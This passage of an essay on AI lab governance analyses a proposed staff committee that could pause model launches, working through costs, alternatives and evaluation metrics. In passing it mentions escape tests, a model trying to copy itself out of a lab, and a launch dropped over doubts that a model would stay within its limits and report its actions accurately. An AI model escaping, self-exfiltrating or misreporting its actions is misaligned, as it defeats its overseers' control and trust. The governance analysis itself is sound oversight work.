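| Friday | The model launches | The model launches, since the review suspends the notice | The panel confirms the pause until the test ends |
| Next Tuesday | The board receives both letters | The panel upholds the notice | The last attempt finishes |
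| Next Wednesday | The model is in public use | The lab restarts the test | The model launches if the results are clean |

A five-day delay to run the missing 40 attempts could reveal a lot, though the chief executive's argument has some merit. If the model would escape in 2 per cent of attempts, there is about a 30 per cent chance that 60 attempts would show no escapes. The other 40 would then have a 55 per cent chance of revealing at least one.

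Under the advisory version, the evaluators get a clear record of their objection and of management's answer. If the lab's framework promised to complete the planned tests, the evaluators could also report the breach to the state, though not in time to affect Friday's launch.

The notice also comes too late. The panel takes longer because its ruling isn't holding up a launch, and the test finishes ten days after the model's public release. Notices would work better for problems without a launch date, such as a badly sealed test environment. The threat of a notice might still help here, because a research director who expects to lose before the panel may prefer to find the computing power on Tuesday.

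This is even more likely if the representatives can pause the launch. In practice, the test would often restart after a phone call, and nobody would record the pause.

### What a pause power would cost

The value of the strongest version depends on how many serious flaws it catches and how many safe launches it delays. Nobody knows either number, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose the lab makes 12 releases a year, and 1 in 24, or one every two years, has a serious flaw that management would miss. If the committee has a 40 per cent chance of catching each flaw, it catches one every five years on average. If it also makes three mistaken pauses a year, each lasting the full ten days, the lab loses 30 days a year, or 150 days for each flaw caught. The power to pause releases is worth having if a flawed release does more harm than 150 days of delay.

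A committee should get credit only for flaws that management misses, because management catches some without help. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). A committee would deserve no credit for agreeing with that decision. The figure of twelve releases a year may be too low for OpenAI, though, because the company had already launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

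The answer changes enormously with the inputs.

| What changes | Flaws caught a year | Days lost a year | Days lost per flaw caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 30 | 150 |
| The committee catches 10 per cent of flaws, not 40 | 0.05 | 30 | 600 |
| 1 release in 120 has a flaw, not 1 in 24 | 0.04 | 30 | 750 |
| Both of these | 0.01 | 30 | 3,000 |
| One mistaken pause a year, not three | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |
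| The panel ends each mistaken pause in two days | 0.2 | 6 | 30 |

A lab can choose how quickly the panel rules, though not how many hidden flaws its models have. If a day of delay costs $2 million and one serious flaw in ten leads to a billion-dollar loss, then a flawed release costs $100 million on average, as much as 50 days of delay. On those figures, the power to pause a release is worth having if pauses last two days, but not if they last ten. But much of the billion-dollar loss would fall on people outside the company, so executives who counted only the company's own costs might reject even two-day pauses.

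The calculation also leaves out how people would react. Managers who know that someone can pause a launch may test more carefully, or they may relax because someone else is checking. Even on the original figures, only about one pause in sixteen would catch a real flaw, so after a few years of mostly false alarms, representatives might stop pausing launches because their colleagues were tired of it.

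The lab could reduce false alarms by allowing a pause only when a planned test is unfinished or management hasn't answered a recommendation on time. The panel could check either fact in an afternoon. But this rule would prevent the representatives from stopping a launch when executives played down alarming results from a finished test, which may be the most important case.

### How this compares with other proposals

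No published proposal seems to combine elected staff seats at a lab with a temporary power to stop a release. The closest proposals give staff either much more power or power that is much less targeted.

Ferreras would let a workers' chamber block the company's main strategic decisions. Its veto wouldn't expire, and no outsider would review it. This would suit a long dispute over the company's direction. But the chamber could also approve a dangerous launch for the sake of its members' shares, and her plan includes no panel that could object.

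*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Each signatory promises to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign too. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first ask staff whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge.

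The pledge addresses competition between labs, which a committee at one lab can't do. But it takes effect only if enough people sign at every company, so too few signatures at one would block it for all of them. It also wouldn't help two evaluators who find an unfinished test. A committee and a pledge could coexist, and the committee's members might be well placed to organise the survey.

If staff won a joint committee through the kind of union contract that Steinhorn wants, management couldn't abolish it alone while the contract lasted.

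A lab could also copy the rule in some industries that any employee may stop unsafe work. But if each employee at a 5,000-person lab used that power once a decade, there would be 500 stops a year. Requiring three elected representatives to agree would prevent most of these, but a lone tester who was right and couldn't persuade them would be ignored.

Management might agree to a committee if enough staff asked for one. Brookings notes that AI researchers have already revolted to get executives to create new oversight bodies.

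### Practical objections

Five more people would read dangerous test results and could leak them. At Anthropic, where at least 200 employees already receive the full Risk Report, they would increase the readership by at most 2.5 per cent. Labs that signed the EU's code must already defend against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The lab could log every document a representative opens and remove weapon-making instructions from the files. If it suspected a representative of leaking, it could suspend their access at once, and the runner-up in the election would take the seat until the arbitrator ruled.

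**Slowness.** Three mistaken ten-day pauses would delay twelve releases by an average of two and a half days each, or half a day if the panel ruled within two days. Labs can evidently cope with longer delays when management chooses them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that news of the Astra cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would presumably rather talk about new models.

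A pause could let a rival gain a few days, which may matter if both companies are about to launch similar models but matters much less over a year. However, no voting rule can make representatives vote to pause if they fear a rival.

A faction could win three seats on a low turnout and use pauses to fight over something else, such as a military contract. The panel would reject those pauses, and the limit of three would soon apply. Labs already have powerful factions, though. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, who challenge executives and shape policy at OpenAI and other labs. OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Nobody elected these researchers, and a committee would give junior testers some influence too.

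**Duplication of auditors.** OpenAI says it is already working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A committee that repeated the testers' work would waste money. But auditors visit for a few weeks and mostly see what the company shows them, whereas the representatives are there all year and hear colleagues' worries. They could meet the auditors without managers present and tell them where to look. Some overlap may even be useful, because one person can make a mistake, as when someone moved the computing power in the middle of a test. Constantin reports that David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, wants labs to copy the layers of backup at nuclear plants so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

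### How to tell within a year whether it works

The lab would have to judge the committee by things that happen more often than prevented disasters. A committee that catches 0.2 serious flaws a year on average has about an 82 per cent chance of catching none in its first year, even if it is working as planned.

| Measure | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written replies on time | At least nine in ten | Management replies promptly but says nothing useful |
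| Planned tests finished before launch | A larger share than in the previous year | Teams start planning shorter tests |
| Fixes finished by the agreed date | Most of them, including the hardest | The committee raises only easy problems |
| Concerns that representatives heard first | Several, some of them serious | Staff pass on routine bugs |
| Panel rulings on pauses | Rulings within two days, with some pauses confirmed | No pauses at all could mean good testing or timid members |
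| Representatives' pay and performance reviews | Similar to those of colleagues in the same jobs | Five people are too few for a firm comparison |
| Confidential staff survey | Most staff can name a representative and would take a concern to one | Staff who trust the committee may still know of nothing to report |

The lab should collect the same figures for the year before the committee starts, where they exist. Otherwise it might credit the committee with an improvement that was already under way. Hospitals could easily have made the same mistake with nurse staffing.

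The lab could also test the committee directly. An outside auditor could prepare ten mock release files during the year, each with a planted error such as a shortened test or a missing incident report, and mix them with real ones. Representatives would know that some files were fake but not which. If they found four of the ten errors, their true success rate could be from about 12 to 74 per cent, so the result wouldn't confirm the invented figure of 40 per cent. But if they found none, the lab would have good reason to retrain them before letting them pause a launch.
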